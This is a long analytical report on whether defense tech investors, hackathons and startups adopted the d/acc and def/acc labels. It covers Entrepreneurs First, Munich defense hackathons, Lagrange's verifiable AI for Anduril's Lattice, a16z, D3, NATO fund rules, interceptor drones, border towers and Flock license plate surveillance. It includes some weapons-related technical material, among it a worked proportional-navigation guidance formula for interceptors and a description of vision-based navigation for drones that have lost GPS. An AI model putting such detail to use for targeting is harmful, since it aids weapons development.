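Parakeet Security sells protection for voice AI, and EF reported six pilots with international businesses. EF presented ChronosDx's biosensing chip as a product for laboratories and diagnostic companies and didn't mention pandemics. The chip could conceivably help detect an outbreak, so ChronosDx might also count as defensive acceleration on a generous reading.

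If the first three companies were all in the cohort, it produced at least one company for armed forces and two for private businesses. If Mutable Tactics came through another EF program, the cohort may have had no military company. One former participant later co-founded a defense hackathon, but that doesn't show what the cohort built.

### How the description changed

Microsoft's account of the cohort lists much the same threats as Clifford's. It adds that def/acc should help preserve "democratic values and open institutions" and advance human agency, which restores a little of what Clifford had dropped. But a company that sells surveillance software to an elected government can also claim to support democratic values, even though such sales do not spread power more widely.

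Clifford later described the program more narrowly. On his website he calls it a 2024 program for founders who wanted to "make a future with powerful AI go well," and says this is what he means by def/acc. He no longer includes nuclear war, missile defense or pandemics. The description is a single sentence in a biography, and Clifford now works at an AI company, so it may reflect his present interests more than the range of startups he funded. But it does agree with the launch post, where he called AI the area he knew best and put all five of his questions under AI.

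In 2025 two EF interns organized a 12-hour hackathon in London on AI safety. Prince and Josh write in *Hacking away at p doom* that they advertised it as AI "security" to broaden its appeal. More than 160 people registered for about 30 places, and Clifford gave the opening talk. Teams had to build something that helped with AI safety or security and could grow into a business that venture investors would fund.

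The invitation, Entrepreneurs First's *AI Security Hackathon*, suggests projects such as detecting fraud with AI-generated voices, testing models for weaknesses, and confining AI agents so they can't interfere with the rest of a computer. Any of these would have suited the 2024 program. But the invitation uses "def/acc" only when describing Clifford, as something he had run. The interns use the term the same way in their own account. They list startups that work on AI safety and organizations that fund them, such as Seldon Lab and Catalyze Impact, but don't apply the label to any of them.

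The hackathon is weak evidence about EF's plans, because the interns acted largely without permission and raised most of the money from BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs courses on AI safety. One hackathon also can't show whether other groups kept using "def/acc." But it does show that people inside EF could organize an event on almost exactly Clifford's theme without needing his term for it.

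### Military startups under their own name

EF has continued to back military companies, but it calls their field defense rather than def/acc. It said its April 2026 Demo Day in San Francisco would feature startups in industrial AI, healthcare, defense, financial technology and construction, among other fields. The announcement of its $200 million fundraising that March doesn't mention def/acc either, although Schmidt, one of the program's advisers, was among the new investors. If EF had wanted to use Buterin's phrase to make weapons more respectable, these announcements would have been good opportunities.

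The evidence for a shift toward weapons is therefore weak, consisting mainly of the missile defense joke, an opening for military founders, and one drone company that may have belonged to the cohort. The evidence that Clifford was comfortable with the state as a customer is stronger. He asked for government tools, recruited former officials, and left out Buterin's distrust of central power. But he named governments as users in only one of his five questions, and the two other companies that were plausibly in the cohort sell to businesses.

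AI security best describes where the program's emphasis went. It was among Clifford's reasons for launching the program, and his later summary mentions little else. His career has moved in the same direction, and he now leads international affairs at Anthropic, where he works with governments on the transition to powerful AI. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reported that he stepped down as ARIA's chair that September after taking the job, while members of Parliament asked how the conflict of interest had been cleared.

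## From cryptocurrency to defense technology

Some people moved into defense tech from cryptocurrency, Buterin's own field. Jonatan Luther-Bergquist worked on blockchain systems before he became an investor and helped start a series of military hackathons. Lagrange, a New York company that built cryptographic tools for blockchains, now offers them to weapons makers. Ethereum developers have also held their own d/acc events, which give some idea of how the people closest to Buterin understand the term.

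Histories like these can show how someone moved from one field to the other and what reasons they gave, but not how common the move is, because people who stay in cryptocurrency rarely announce it. The reasons also call for some caution, because Luther-Bergquist and Lagrange's chief executive gave them in public while trying to attract founders or customers.

### Inflection's thesis

Luther-Bergquist is a partner at Inflection, a small venture firm in Munich. Resilience Media's *Europe's Defense Tech Moment* (2025) describes him as a founding member of the European Blockchain Association with a strong interest in decentralized systems and privacy. Inflection's founder, Alexander Lange, also has a background in cryptocurrency. Finoa, which holds cryptocurrency for professional investors, introduces him as one of its first customers in *Interview with Alexander Lange, Founder of Inflection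 VC*.

Inflection says in its *Thesis 2.0* (2023) that it will back "sovereign computation," meaning technology that lets nations, organizations and individuals control their own critical resources. It invested in Flashbots, for its work on encrypted computation, and Anytype, whose software keeps people's data on their own devices. It also invested in Lodestar, which works on security in space, and Ark, which makes software for controlling fleets of robots. The firm calls individual privacy foundational to liberal societies and also expects intelligent machines to "replace humans on the battlefield."

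Inflection dates the first version of its thesis to 13 November 2023, two weeks before Buterin published his essay, so d/acc can't have been the starting point. The firm revised the thesis a year later, when it could have adopted Buterin's phrase, but the revised text doesn't mention it.

The two programs overlap in favoring systems that people can check for themselves over systems they have to trust. But Inflection lists nations, organizations and individuals together without ranking them. Under its thesis, a ministry that encrypts its files against foreign spies gains sovereignty, and so does a citizen who encrypts messages against the ministry. A founder therefore can't use the thesis to decide what to do when the ministry wants to read the citizen's messages, whereas Buterin's condition about central power would favor the citizen.

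Lange published an essay called "Crypto as Defence Tech" on 10 June 2024. Its title comes closer to linking the two fields than anything else from the firm, but it could refer to several things, such as cryptography for armies, donations to a country under attack, or protection for individuals against their own government. It is unclear whether the essay cites Buterin.

Luther-Bergquist's 2025 report, *Europe's New Defense*, is about which European defense companies could become very valuable. He described three likely kinds to Resilience Media. One, like Anduril, sells complete systems directly to governments. Another makes a difficult component, such as a computer for drones, and sells it to several large contractors. The last invents something fundamentally new, perhaps a material or a form of propulsion, and may reach civilian customers after starting with an army. He connected this research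 with Inflection's thesis on sovereign computing and didn't mention d/acc. The interview doesn't establish whether the report cites Buterin, but the criteria Luther-Bergquist described were market size and the difficulty of selling to governments.

### From El Segundo to Munich

The hackathons began with a friend of Luther-Bergquist's, Benjamin Wolba, who told his story in Tech.eu's *The hackathon that became Europe's defence startup ecosystem*. Wolba has a doctorate in physics and never served in the military. He joined Entrepreneurs First after his studies but didn't find the right cofounder, and later spent two years at Lunar Ventures, an early-stage fund. While in Silicon Valley in February 2024, he became fascinated by a defense hackathon in El Segundo, near Los Angeles. He messaged Luther-Bergquist, and they decided to try one in Europe.

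Inflection announced the hackathon on 21 May 2024, the day after Clifford launched def/acc. Its announcement, *European Defense Tech Hackathon* (2024), lists Entrepreneurs First as an organizer and has a heading that refers to "a Europe in need of acceleration." European Defense Tech Hub's event page, also titled *European Defense Tech Hackathon* (2024), advertises work on "defensive and life-preserving technology" under the slogan "Let's accelerate!" Neither page uses the terms d/acc or def/acc. Startup people had been urging each other to accelerate for some time, so the shared vocabulary is weak evidence that anyone was borrowing from Buterin.

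The organizers drew their reasons mainly from the war in Ukraine. Inflection describes about 80 drone operators in Kyiv who worked directly with artillery crews early in the war, mostly using civilian drones that cost around $1,000, compared with $39 million for an American Reaper. The firm also worried that Europe could no longer rely on the United States. Luther-Bergquist was blunter the following February, saying that Europe had neither the money nor the people, so its only solution was to develop and adopt technology (Sraders, 2025, *Defence tech hackers all in on AI and drones at Munich hackathon*).

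About 150 people came to the first hackathon in Munich in June 2024 and built 34 projects, from air defense to mine-clearing equipment. Ukraine's defense ministry helped make the challenges relevant. The events now typically begin with workshops on subjects such as building drones and treating the wounded. Teams of two to six people then have 48 hours to make a working prototype for a panel of military experts, investors and defense companies. Participants register individually so the organizers can screen them.

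The February 2025 hackathon in Munich offered no prize money. Wolba told Sraders that the organizers would rather help a good team raise $1 million than have it chase $5,000. Companies used the event for recruiting, and a cofounder of the German drone maker Quantum Systems compared it to an easy job interview. Luther-Bergquist had recently helped arrange two interviews at Helsing, which makes AI for weapons. Counting new startups therefore leaves out some of the hackathons' effect on careers.

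The organizers, who call themselves the European Defense Tech Hub, had held 35 hackathons by June 2026, according to Tech.eu. More than 400 teams had taken part, and around 40 had formed companies, about half of which had tested their products in Ukraine. Many participants attend several events, so the share of people who start a company is harder to estimate than the share of teams.

The best known is Zero Industries, whose founders met at the hackathons. It makes a navigation system for drones that have lost their GPS signal, which often happens near the front because both sides jam it. A camera films the ground, and an onboard computer compares the images with a stored map to work out the drone's position. The system could guide drones carrying blood to a field hospital or explosives to a target.

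Luther-Bergquist is the only person in this history who clearly moved from blockchains to defense. Wolba came from physics and venture capital, and had left Entrepreneurs First well before Clifford's program existed.

### What the hackathons decentralize

Wolba told Tech.eu that the hub is "intentionally decentralised" and that founders choose their own path instead of following an accelerator's program. He also said the movement grew from the bottom up without relying on government grants. Inflection had used similar language about Ukraine, where companies, volunteers and military units were inventing things at the same time. It also thought texting Ukrainian officials about what they needed was more "democratic" than dealing with secretive procurement departments.

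All of this concerns who gets to propose and build a weapon, while Buterin's condition concerns who holds power once it works. Suppose 34 teams each freely choose their own project, and the best team sells a targeting system to its defense ministry under a secret contract. The ministry alone would then decide how to use the system, even though the process of inventing it was decentralized.

The Kyiv drone operators fit Buterin's condition better. Many of the drones were consumer products that people outside the army could buy and fly, so for a while more people had some military power. That becomes less true as an army buys drones by the thousand and trains its own pilots. Having many small suppliers may still weaken the largest contractors, which has some value, but it distributes contracts more than control over force.

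The hub came closer to Buterin's concerns with a later hackathon on stopping drones. Its invitation, European Defense Tech Hub's *European Defense Tech Hackathon*, describes drone alerts as a threat to the freedom to travel. A detector that keeps an airport open protects passengers without having to collect information about them.

### How Lagrange's proofs work

Lagrange's main product, DeepProve, is software for zero-knowledge machine learning. It produces a proof that a particular AI model ran correctly on particular data. The company has raised $21.5 million from investors including the cryptocurrency fund 1kx and Founders Fund, which also backed Anduril.

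Ismael Hishon-Rezaizadeh, the chief executive, explained the move into defense in *Solving The AI Black Box* (2025), an episode of Epicenter, a podcast about blockchains and decentralization. He complained that investors had put an estimated billion dollars into zero-knowledge proofs, mainly to launch more efficient tokens, and he included his own company in that criticism. He cited Alex Karp of Palantir and Palmer Luckey of Anduril, who argue that American engineers have wasted their talents on consumer apps. He wanted to use the technology to increase freedom and "the hegemony of the United States globally," and also saw a "tremendous commercial opportunity."

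Hishon-Rezaizadeh didn't mention d/acc in the Epicenter interview, and his argument is close to the bet on American power that Buterin had criticized in 2023. It also fits poorly with Luther-Bergquist's reasons, because he wanted to help America dominate, while Luther-Bergquist wanted Europe to stop depending on America.

Lagrange built its best-documented military demonstration on Lattice, Anduril's software for coordinating drones and other equipment. Lagrange Labs' *Lagrange Demonstrates Verifiable AI Autonomy in Anduril Lattice SDK Environment* describes a reconnaissance system that judges whether an approaching object is a threat, chooses whether to evade, intercept or watch it, and then converts that choice into a direction, speed and position. DeepProve produces a proof for each of these three decisions.

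In general terms, such a proof works as follows. Whoever authorizes the model first makes a commitment to it, which is a short code that fixes the model's internal numbers without revealing them. Call the numbers W and the commitment C. A sensor makes a similar commitment D to its reading, x. The model then gives an answer y, such as "intercept," and the software proves this statement:

There exist W and x such that C commits to W, D commits to x, and y = f(W, x).

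Here f is the model's known structure, which specifies how its internal numbers are combined with the reading. The checker receives C, D, y and the proof, but not W or x. If someone swaps in another model or changes the reading after the sensor has committed to it, the proof will almost certainly fail.

The checker's computer can do this without repeating all the work. Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying large grids of numbers, and the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check such a product in the 1970s. To test a claim that P × Q = R, the checker picks a random column of numbers v and computes whether P(Qv) = Rv. For 1,000 by 1,000 grids, this takes about 3 million multiplications, compared with a billion to recompute the product the ordinary way. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime p, a wrong answer passes with probability at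 most 1/p. Freivalds's test alone hides nothing, so zero-knowledge systems combine similar random checks with commitments that keep the numbers secret.

Producing a proof usually takes much more computing than running the model, which is a problem on a small drone. Lagrange Labs says it produces proofs fast enough for tactical decisions. The larger models it lists as examples are GPT-2, Llama and Gemma 3, which are far from the best available. Hishon-Rezaizadeh himself told Epicenter that nobody would use the one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 for anything.

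The proof also can't show that the model was right. In the same interview, Hishon-Rezaizadeh argued that a weapon able to tell a Russian tank from a school bus would be much better than an ordinary mine, which is a fair point. But if the model mistakes the bus for a tank, the proof will still pass, because the authorized model did run on the actual sensor reading. It will also pass if an enemy fools the sensor with a decoy. Hishon-Rezaizadeh said such proofs allow people to determine why a system made a decision. The proofs identify the model and the data, which would help an investigator, but the investigator would still have to examine both to find out why the model mistook the bus for a tank.

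The company's announcements make its military business sound more advanced than it probably is. Lagrange called the Lattice work the "first production demonstration" of its kind, but on the podcast Hishon-Rezaizadeh called it a proof of concept. Outside developers can build on Lattice, so the demonstration doesn't show that Anduril bought anything. Lagrange has also announced that it is an approved supplier to Lockheed Martin, without naming a contract. In a similar announcement about Raytheon, it mentioned both the Patriot system, which shoots down missiles, and the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that attacks targets on land.

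Lagrange's counts of its proofs are also puzzling. In the Lattice announcement, the company says it has produced 11 million proofs "in production." In the Lockheed announcement, it attributes more than 11 million to "production defense environments." Both statements can be true only if nearly all the proofs were for defense, yet Hishon-Rezaizadeh described the company as working with almost every business that combines AI and cryptocurrency.

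### Whose secrets the proofs protect

A zero-knowledge proof hides information from whoever checks it, but the machine that runs the model and computes the proof usually has access to all the data. The same mathematics can therefore protect very different people, depending on who runs the machine and who checks the proof.

| Use | Who computes the proof | Who checks it | What the checker can't see |
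|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting an infection | The patient's phone | A health agency | The patient's name and the rest of the record |
| Lattice demonstration | The military system | Commanders or an oversight body | How the model works and what data it used |
| Sharing intelligence among allies | The country with the secret model | An allied country | The model and the classified data |

The patient uses a proof to keep a secret from an institution, while in the military cases an institution keeps the secret, sometimes from the people who are supposed to oversee it. Lagrange's general argument for DeepProve, which Buterin might endorse, is that users of AI shouldn't have to take an institution's word for what a model did. But when the customer is an army, outsiders still have to trust the army's choice of model.

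Lagrange's approach has some merit where an army would otherwise tell its overseers nothing, since a proof would at least let a parliamentary committee confirm that the approved model had made a decision. An ally could also check a warning about a hostile ship without seeing the satellite pictures behind it. The danger is that an army may offer a proof when it could have let the committee inspect the model itself.

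Hishon-Rezaizadeh was less sympathetic to ordinary people's privacy. He told Epicenter that private chatbots running on public models were mostly curiosities, and suggested that people with such secret questions probably shouldn't be asking them. But he said his technology should protect the data people send to a model as well as the model itself. A zero-knowledge proof alone doesn't protect that data when the model runs on a company's server, because the company has to receive the question to answer it. The user would need another technique, such as computing on encrypted data, which Lagrange says it can also build.

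The proofs don't restrain a bad commander either. Hishon-Rezaizadeh described underwater drones that would attack only after receiving proof that the correct model, using the correct data, had recommended the attack. This could stop a hacker from taking them over. But it would also make the drones more reliably obey whoever chose the model, and Buterin fears robot armies because they can't refuse an order.

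A country could use the same tools to divide control. Its law might require the drones to check for an independent official's signature before firing, much as Buterin's switch for AI chips requires several bodies to sign. Lagrange describes no such arrangement. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires only "appropriate levels" of human judgment, although Hishon-Rezaizadeh believed that American doctrine always requires a human operator to approve an attack.

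Decentralization has become optional in Lagrange's product. Its blockchain customers get their proofs from a network of independent operators, who put up the project's token as a stake. Hishon-Rezaizadeh said defense customers could choose that network or run the software centrally. The core software is the same either way, and in June 2026 the company made all of it available for anyone to use (Lagrange Labs, 2026). That fits Buterin's preference for open tools, since a hospital or a human rights group could now use DeepProve without needing a defense company's permission.

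Hishon-Rezaizadeh also wants to apply another idea from blockchains to swarms of drones that have one owner but no central computer. The computers behind a blockchain have to agree on one ledger even if some of them fail, and drones that lose contact with their base similarly have to agree on what to do next. Under the usual assumptions, a group of n machines can tolerate f that stop responding if n ≥ 2f + 1, and f that send false information if n ≥ 3f + 1. A swarm of ten could therefore tolerate losing four drones, or having three taken over by an enemy. Hishon-Rezaizadeh hopes a swarm could carry on after losing half its drones, but the survivors would then also need a safe way to stop counting the missing ones.

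### Ethereum's d/acc days

The developers who kept Buterin's term "d/acc" for their events had different interests. Devcon held its d/acc day in November 2024, five months after the first Munich hackathon, and Buterin gave a ten-minute talk, *The d/acc Vision* (Buterin, 2024). The organizers' list of themes included nothing military, though someone may have mentioned drones on stage. By then, anyone who wanted a session on defense startups could have found plenty of speakers.

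A year later, another Ethereum conference, Devconnect in Argentina, included a full d/acc day. The wallet maker imToken used the event to explain the idea to its users. It described cryptocurrency as protection against banks and platforms that can freeze people's accounts, fake content made with AI, and companies that collect too much personal data. The technologies it wanted to speed up were all for civilian use, and included easier ways to recover a lost wallet and cryptography that could withstand future quantum computers.

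This interpretation is imToken's own, and it recommends wallets, the kind of product the company sells. imToken calls blockchains one of the strongest defensive technologies ever invented, a much stronger claim than Buterin made. Buterin had expected this sort of relabeling, which in this case moved the meaning of "defense" slightly further from missiles.

In 2026 the Ethereum Foundation, which supports Ethereum's development, adopted a mandate that also stresses individual freedom. Blockchain Commons quotes Buterin's description of Ethereum as a sanctuary technology, which should ensure that no one's "victory in cyberspace can be total." Hishon-Rezaizadeh had told Epicenter a few months earlier that he didn't think anyone in crypto wanted to live in a world where the West doesn't win. Buterin wants a technology that prevents anyone from winning completely, while Hishon-Rezaizadeh wants his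 to help one side win. A person could hold both views, since Buterin's is about computer networks and Hishon-Rezaizadeh's is about countries.

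## How defense investors describe their work and their products

Investors in military startups had their own names for their work before Buterin published his essay in November 2023. Andreessen's firm, a16z, began using "American Dynamism" in 2021. NATO members agreed to create the NATO Innovation Fund in 2022, and D3, a fund that backs military startups, many of them Ukrainian, launched in July 2023. Neither "d/acc" nor "def/acc" appears in the mission statements of a16z and the NATO fund, or in the coverage of D3's public debut in 2025.

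| Investor | Stated purpose | Whom it means to protect | Main buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Dynamism (a16z) | Support the American national interest | Americans | The US government, plus private customers in fields such as housing |
| D3 | Help Ukraine win and build NATO's future defenses | Ukraine, then the rest of Europe | Ukraine's forces and allied defense ministries |
| NATO Innovation Fund | Strengthen the alliance's defense, security and resilience | A billion people in NATO countries | Defense ministries and civilian businesses |

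### National interest, Ukraine and the alliance

*Investing in American Dynamism* (Ulevitch and Boyle, 2022) lists defense and public safety among the American Dynamism practice's fields, along with education, housing and manufacturing, so the practice is much broader than defense tech. According to a16z's *America is Building again*, American Dynamism companies view the government as a "customer, competitor, or key stakeholder." The word "competitor" allows for some decentralization, since a startup might offer something the state now provides, such as schooling.

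a16z judges defense startups by how quickly they can sell to the government. Its *American Dynamism Summit 2026* praises companies for winning a program of record, meaning a purchase the government has written into its long-term budget, within a few years of their founding. a16z says Anduril took three years. Anduril was founded in 2017, so a16z is probably referring to the surveillance towers that US Customs and Border Protection made a program of record in 2020, rather than a weapon.

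The main threat in a16z's material is a rival power. a16z's *American Dynamism 50* describes a hypothetical Chinese attack on Taiwan in 2027 that cuts off batteries, motors and most of the world's advanced chips. a16z wants American factories, which would help in a blockade but do little toward Buterin's goal of villages that can manage without distant suppliers.

Other investors are just as direct about taking sides. In *Silicon Valley startups are invading the military market* (Mathews, 2024), Venky Ganesan of Menlo Ventures argues that investors need to cooperate with the American government and "can't be neutral on this." Buterin had questioned this kind of confidence in one country.

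D3 has a narrower purpose. Resilience Media's *D3 Steps Out of Stealth* (2025) sums up the fund's thesis as "no dual-use distractions, no commercial pivots." By then, D3 had made 16 investments in products including mine-clearing drones, microphones that detect approaching threats, ground robots, and software that coordinates groups of robots. Some of these products are plainly protective, but the robots could also be used in an assault, and D3 doesn't claim otherwise.

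Governments buy these products, though not always the governments whose soldiers use them. D3 told its investors in a letter that the German defense ministry was financing 10,000 small Linza drones, which the Ukrainian company Frontline would build near Munich in a joint venture and send to Ukraine. In another letter, D3 wrote that London couldn't sustain the cost of defending itself against the kind of air attack Ukraine faces.

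When EIFO, a Danish state fund, invested in D3, D3's managing partner, Eveline Buchatskiy, told EIFO that she was helping to build "a resilient, democratic Europe." Buterin also uses the words "resilient" and "democratic," but Buchatskiy was talking about protecting democratic countries from Russia, not from their own governments.

The NATO Innovation Fund talks about resilience more than anyone. Twenty-four NATO members back it (NATO Innovation Fund, 2025), and its investments range from optical links for AI computers to airships that monitor the Arctic. In *Responsible Investing in Defence, Security and Resilience*, Murray, Schneider-Sikorsky and Latham (2025), who all work for the fund or sit on its board, urge financiers to take a view of defense "beyond warfare" so that they stop treating the industry like gambling or tobacco.

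Of the three, this comes closest to changing what "defense" means. But NATO had set resilience requirements for its members in 2016, in areas such as food, water and energy supplies, so the fund did not need to borrow the idea from Buterin.

Some investors talk mainly about their own careers. Point72 Ventures' *Defense Tech* tells founders that the work is personal because the team's experience includes the CIA, the Navy and Northrop Grumman, a large weapons maker. Its intended customers are people "working across national security." By contrast, Weinberg's *Agentic tech to counter digital authoritarianism; introducing ex/ante* announces a fund meant to give people control over their own data, assets and information. This purpose is far closer to Buterin's second condition than anything in the table.

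### Who uses the phrase

No fund, founder or accelerator is known to market a military, border or policing product as d/acc or def/acc, though a few may do so in pitch decks or social media posts, which are hard to survey. The closest candidate is Mutable Tactics, the drone software company backed by Entrepreneurs First, but only because it may have gone through the def/acc program.

The people who do use the phrase "defensive acceleration" mostly work on cryptography, biology or AI safety. Owocki (2026) categorized the field in *d/acc Market Map* for Gitcoin, a platform that raises money for open-source projects around Ethereum. His categories include pandemic detection, encrypted messaging, local energy and voting tools, but none covers weapons, borders or policing. He also mentions the def/acc program as a sign that institutions now take defensive technology seriously as a business.

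The directory in the *d/acc Market Map* names about 70 projects, most of them cryptocurrency or privacy software. It lists no arms makers, and it omits Lagrange. It doesn't exclude governments, since it includes the land registries of Rwanda and Dubai. Gitcoin lists itself and has an interest in a definition that favors the kind of project it funds.

AI safety groups have kept using the accelerator's spelling. BlueDot Impact, the main funder of the interns' hackathon in London, ran its own in San Francisco in November 2025. In *DEF/ACC Hackathon* (2025), BlueDot invited engineers to "defend the world from advanced threats" and suggested projects on AI monitoring, screening orders for synthetic DNA, repairing insecure code, and protection against AI that invades privacy. There was no military track. By including privacy, BlueDot restored a part of Buterin's program that Clifford's launch post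 had dropped.

Entrepreneurs First has kept its military events separate from def/acc. In *El Segundo Defense Tech Hackathon*, Entrepreneurs First, Apollo Defense and 8VC, a venture firm that helped found several defense companies, promised participants problems chosen with the Pentagon, including how to stop drones and how to fight with radio signals. Tiku and Dwoskin's *How Silicon Valley learned to love America, drones and glory* (2024) probably describes the same event, where a judge called for technology "for the defense of the West." If so, Entrepreneurs First was already recruiting for military startups before it launched def/acc in May 2024, without relying on Buterin's phrase.

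Defense companies may have little to gain from the phrase "defensive acceleration". Most procurement officers have probably never heard of it, and those who have may associate it with cryptocurrency. This is a guess, since none of these investors has explained why they don't use it.

### Where investors draw the line

Some venture funds have agreements with their backers that bar them from investing in weapons or weapons software. Steven Simoni, who left a restaurant technology business to build gun turrets that shoot down drones, told Mathews that many funds had amended their agreements and that others were reading theirs more loosely. Simoni was raising money at the time, so he saw many of these negotiations, but mostly with investors willing to meet him.

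Mathews notes that a weapon for destroying drones differs from one for killing people, and that each fund sets its own limits. *Unicorns for Uniforms* (2024), a critical article in Opinio Juris, questions whether investors' old reluctance was ever very strong, given how quickly they got over it. Slow government purchasing had also kept funds away, regardless of what their managers thought of war.

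Public investors' rules are easier to check because they publish them. The NATO Innovation Fund's *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy* (2026) excludes companies whose primary activity is making or trading weapons that international law prohibits, naming cluster bombs, anti-personnel mines, and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It also excludes investments in tobacco, gambling and fracking. The strategy has no test for whether a lawful weapon is defensive.

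Legal limits on weapons don't always match the distinction between defensive and offensive ones. An anti-personnel mine stays where it is buried and mostly hurts people who advance, which makes it one of the more defensive weapons an army has. It also kills farmers and children for decades afterward, and most countries have banned it for that reason. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states recently left the treaty because they want mines on their borders with Russia and Belarus, but the fund won't finance a company that makes them. Long-range attack drones are lawful, and the fund's published exclusions don't prevent it from investing in companies that make them.

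The fund's staff also consider a company's leadership, the risks to people affected by its product, and NATO's principles for AI, which call for human responsibility and a clear way to trace how a system reached its result. For an autonomous drone, Murray and colleagues explain, the staff would check the training data and the company's testing. These checks could catch a careless company, but they don't require a customer to share power with anyone.

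The European Investment Bank, owned by the EU's member states, uses a stricter measure. It invests in many European venture funds through its investment arm, the EIF. Until 2024, it required dual-use companies to expect more than half their revenue from civilian customers. Under rules that EIB Group (2026) approved in April, a defense fund with EIF money must put at least two-thirds of its invested capital into businesses that aren't involved in weapons or ammunition.

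If such a fund invests €90 million, at most €30 million can go to companies that might make weapons. An interceptor that rams drones presumably counts as a weapon, so its maker would compete for that €30 million. A company that makes surveillance cameras for the police could draw on the whole €90 million. The rule limits funding for weapons but does not distinguish between products that protect people and products that monitor them.

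The EIB Group lets these funds back military companies only in the EU, Norway, Switzerland, Iceland and Liechtenstein. That excludes Britain and Ukraine, even though Ukraine is fighting an invasion. A Ukrainian drone maker would probably have to set up a company inside the EU to qualify.

Some people around d/acc want investors to ask about offense directly. Gitcoin's *dacc ecosystem funding defensive technology* proposes that funders check whether a product will still be defensive if it succeeds, as well as whether it will work. It is hard to tell whether a component will stay defensive. For example, the startup directory of Y Combinator (2026), an American accelerator, lists Vernius Systems, a three-person company that makes a small radar for steering interceptors into drones. Vernius wants its radar to be cheap enough to put on every drone, presumably including attack drones.

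### Interceptor drones

Interceptor drones exist because older ways of shooting down aircraft cost too much. The U.S. Army asked for a cheap, mobile system after drones appeared along NATO's eastern border, and chose Merops, which launches small interceptors from a truck. Eric Schmidt, one of Clifford's recruits for the def/acc program, has backed the company that makes it. He personally links def/acc to defense tech, though he was interested in military technology before either phrase was in use.

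In a typical interception, ground-based radar, microphones or radio receivers detect something in the air. Software combines the readings into a track, an estimate of where the object is and how it's moving. An operator or a program classifies the object as hostile and launches the interceptor, which flies toward the point where the two should meet.

Many guided interceptors find that place with a simple rule. If the target stays in the same direction while it gets closer, the two are going to collide. If the direction drifts, the interceptor has to turn:

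a = N × V × ω

Here a is the sideways acceleration, V is the closing speed between the interceptor and the target, ω is how fast the direction to the target is rotating, and N is a constant, usually between 3 and 5. With N = 3, a closing speed of 80 meters per second, and a rotation of 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) per second, the interceptor accelerates sideways at 12 meters per second squared, a little more than the acceleration due to gravity. As ω approaches zero, the interceptor stops turning.

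Interceptors stop drones in different ways. Anduril's Anvil rams the drone, while Fortem's DroneHunter can catch it in a net. DCVC, one of Fortem's investors, recommends nets for cities in *How Fortem is helping the U.S. and its allies get ahead*, because conventional weapons could endanger the people below. The Swedish Kreuger100 saves money by carrying no expensive sensors, and its maker wants to sell it to armies, police forces and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Defence Blog's *Swedish startup develops low-cost interceptor for drone defense*.

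The interceptor needs very little information about people, and most of the data stays in the buyer's network. Tytan, a German company backed by D3 and the NATO fund, sells software that connects its interceptors to an army's existing radars, sensors and battlefield management systems, as the NATO Innovation Fund (2026) explained in February. The tracks are therefore visible to officers with access to those systems, but not to the public. Radio detectors raise more of a privacy problem than radar because some can also locate the person flying the drone, who might be smuggling goods or photographing a wedding.

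A company can change customers without changing its product much. Dedrone first sold its drone detectors to airports, stadiums and prisons, then signed 16 defense contracts in 2023. "That was not the original idea," Ganesan told Mathews. Cambridge Aerospace, which D3 presented as an answer to attacks on cities like London, will also supply its Skyhammer interceptor to partners in the Gulf, according to its investors Glein, Kinsey and colleagues. Buterin's warning about later customers applies here, although an interceptor is much less troubling to pass on than a missile that hits buildings.

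### Border surveillance towers

Anduril's towers on the US-Mexico border are designed to detect people rather than drones. According to Customs and Border Protection's July 2020 announcement of the program of record, each tower's radar scans for movement, a camera turns toward whatever moved, and software checks whether the image shows something of interest. If it does, the system alerts a Border Patrol agent. The towers run on renewable energy, so the agency can put them in remote places without power lines. The agency planned to have 200 towers by 2022, and Anduril later reported delivering its 300th.

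Border Patrol agents use the images and decide what to do about them. People who live near a tower have no comparable access. In a 2014 privacy assessment, the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees Border Patrol, acknowledged that its border surveillance systems collect personal information, including video and people's locations. The software described in 2020 only had to detect a person, not identify them. That offers some protection, although an agent who stops the person can find out who they are.

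The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has mapped hundreds of border towers made by Anduril and other companies, and objects that some are close enough to homes that they can be used to watch the residents. Anduril cofounder Palmer Luckey's general answer to critics of his government work is that elected officials, not technology executives, should set policy. This is a respectable view of democracy, but it leaves residents relying on the government that runs the cameras to protect their privacy.

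### License plate readers

Sourcery's *How Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, & David Ulevitch Started a16z’s American Dynamism* names Flock Safety and Anduril among the practice's early investments. Flock, which belongs to the practice's "public safety" field, rents out roadside cameras that photograph passing vehicles. Software reads each plate and records the time, the place and details such as the car's color, make or roof rack, so police can look for a car even if they don't know its plate number.

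Flock stores the pictures on cloud servers for its customers, which include police departments, businesses and neighborhood associations. The company says that the customers own the data and that it deletes the pictures after 30 days by default. A driver who passes five cameras a day is photographed 150 times in that period, which can be enough to show where that person works, worships or spends the night.

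A police department can share its Flock cameras with other departments, and departments that join the national search can look up records from participating cameras across the country. An officer types in a reason for the search, and Flock logs it. Ordinarily, nobody outside the department has to approve the search first.

In May 2025, 404 Media reported that a Texas sheriff's office had searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman and given her abortion as the reason. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety, and Flock called the coverage misleading, saying the officers had been trying to find a missing person. Records published that October made this defense look much weaker, because they showed that deputies had opened a death investigation over the fetus and asked prosecutors whether they could charge her.

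Federal access caused a separate dispute. Illinois restricts the use of plate data for immigration enforcement, and in August 2025 its secretary of state said that Customs and Border Protection had been able to search data from the state. Flock paused its trial programs with federal agencies. Its chief executive, Garrett Langley, admitted that the company had communicated poorly and hadn't built separate permissions for federal users. A town that bought cameras to find stolen cars could therefore end up sharing data with an agency it had never agreed to work with.

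Flock's defenders point out that police recover stolen cars and find kidnapped children this way, and that the logs make misuse easier to detect. Reporters did learn about many of the searches by requesting the logs from local police departments, but only after the officers had seen the results.

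## Funding figures and what venture capital rewards

The market that includes makers of interceptors, border towers and plate readers has grown quickly, though estimates of its size vary widely by source. The most detailed European figures cover defense, security and resilience (DSR), a category that runs from weapons software to health preparedness. Dealroom and NATO Innovation Fund's *Defence, Security and Resilience in Europe* (2025) puts venture funding for DSR startups at $5.2 billion in 2024, or 10 percent of all European venture capital. The 2026 edition reports $8.7 billion and 13 percent for 2025.

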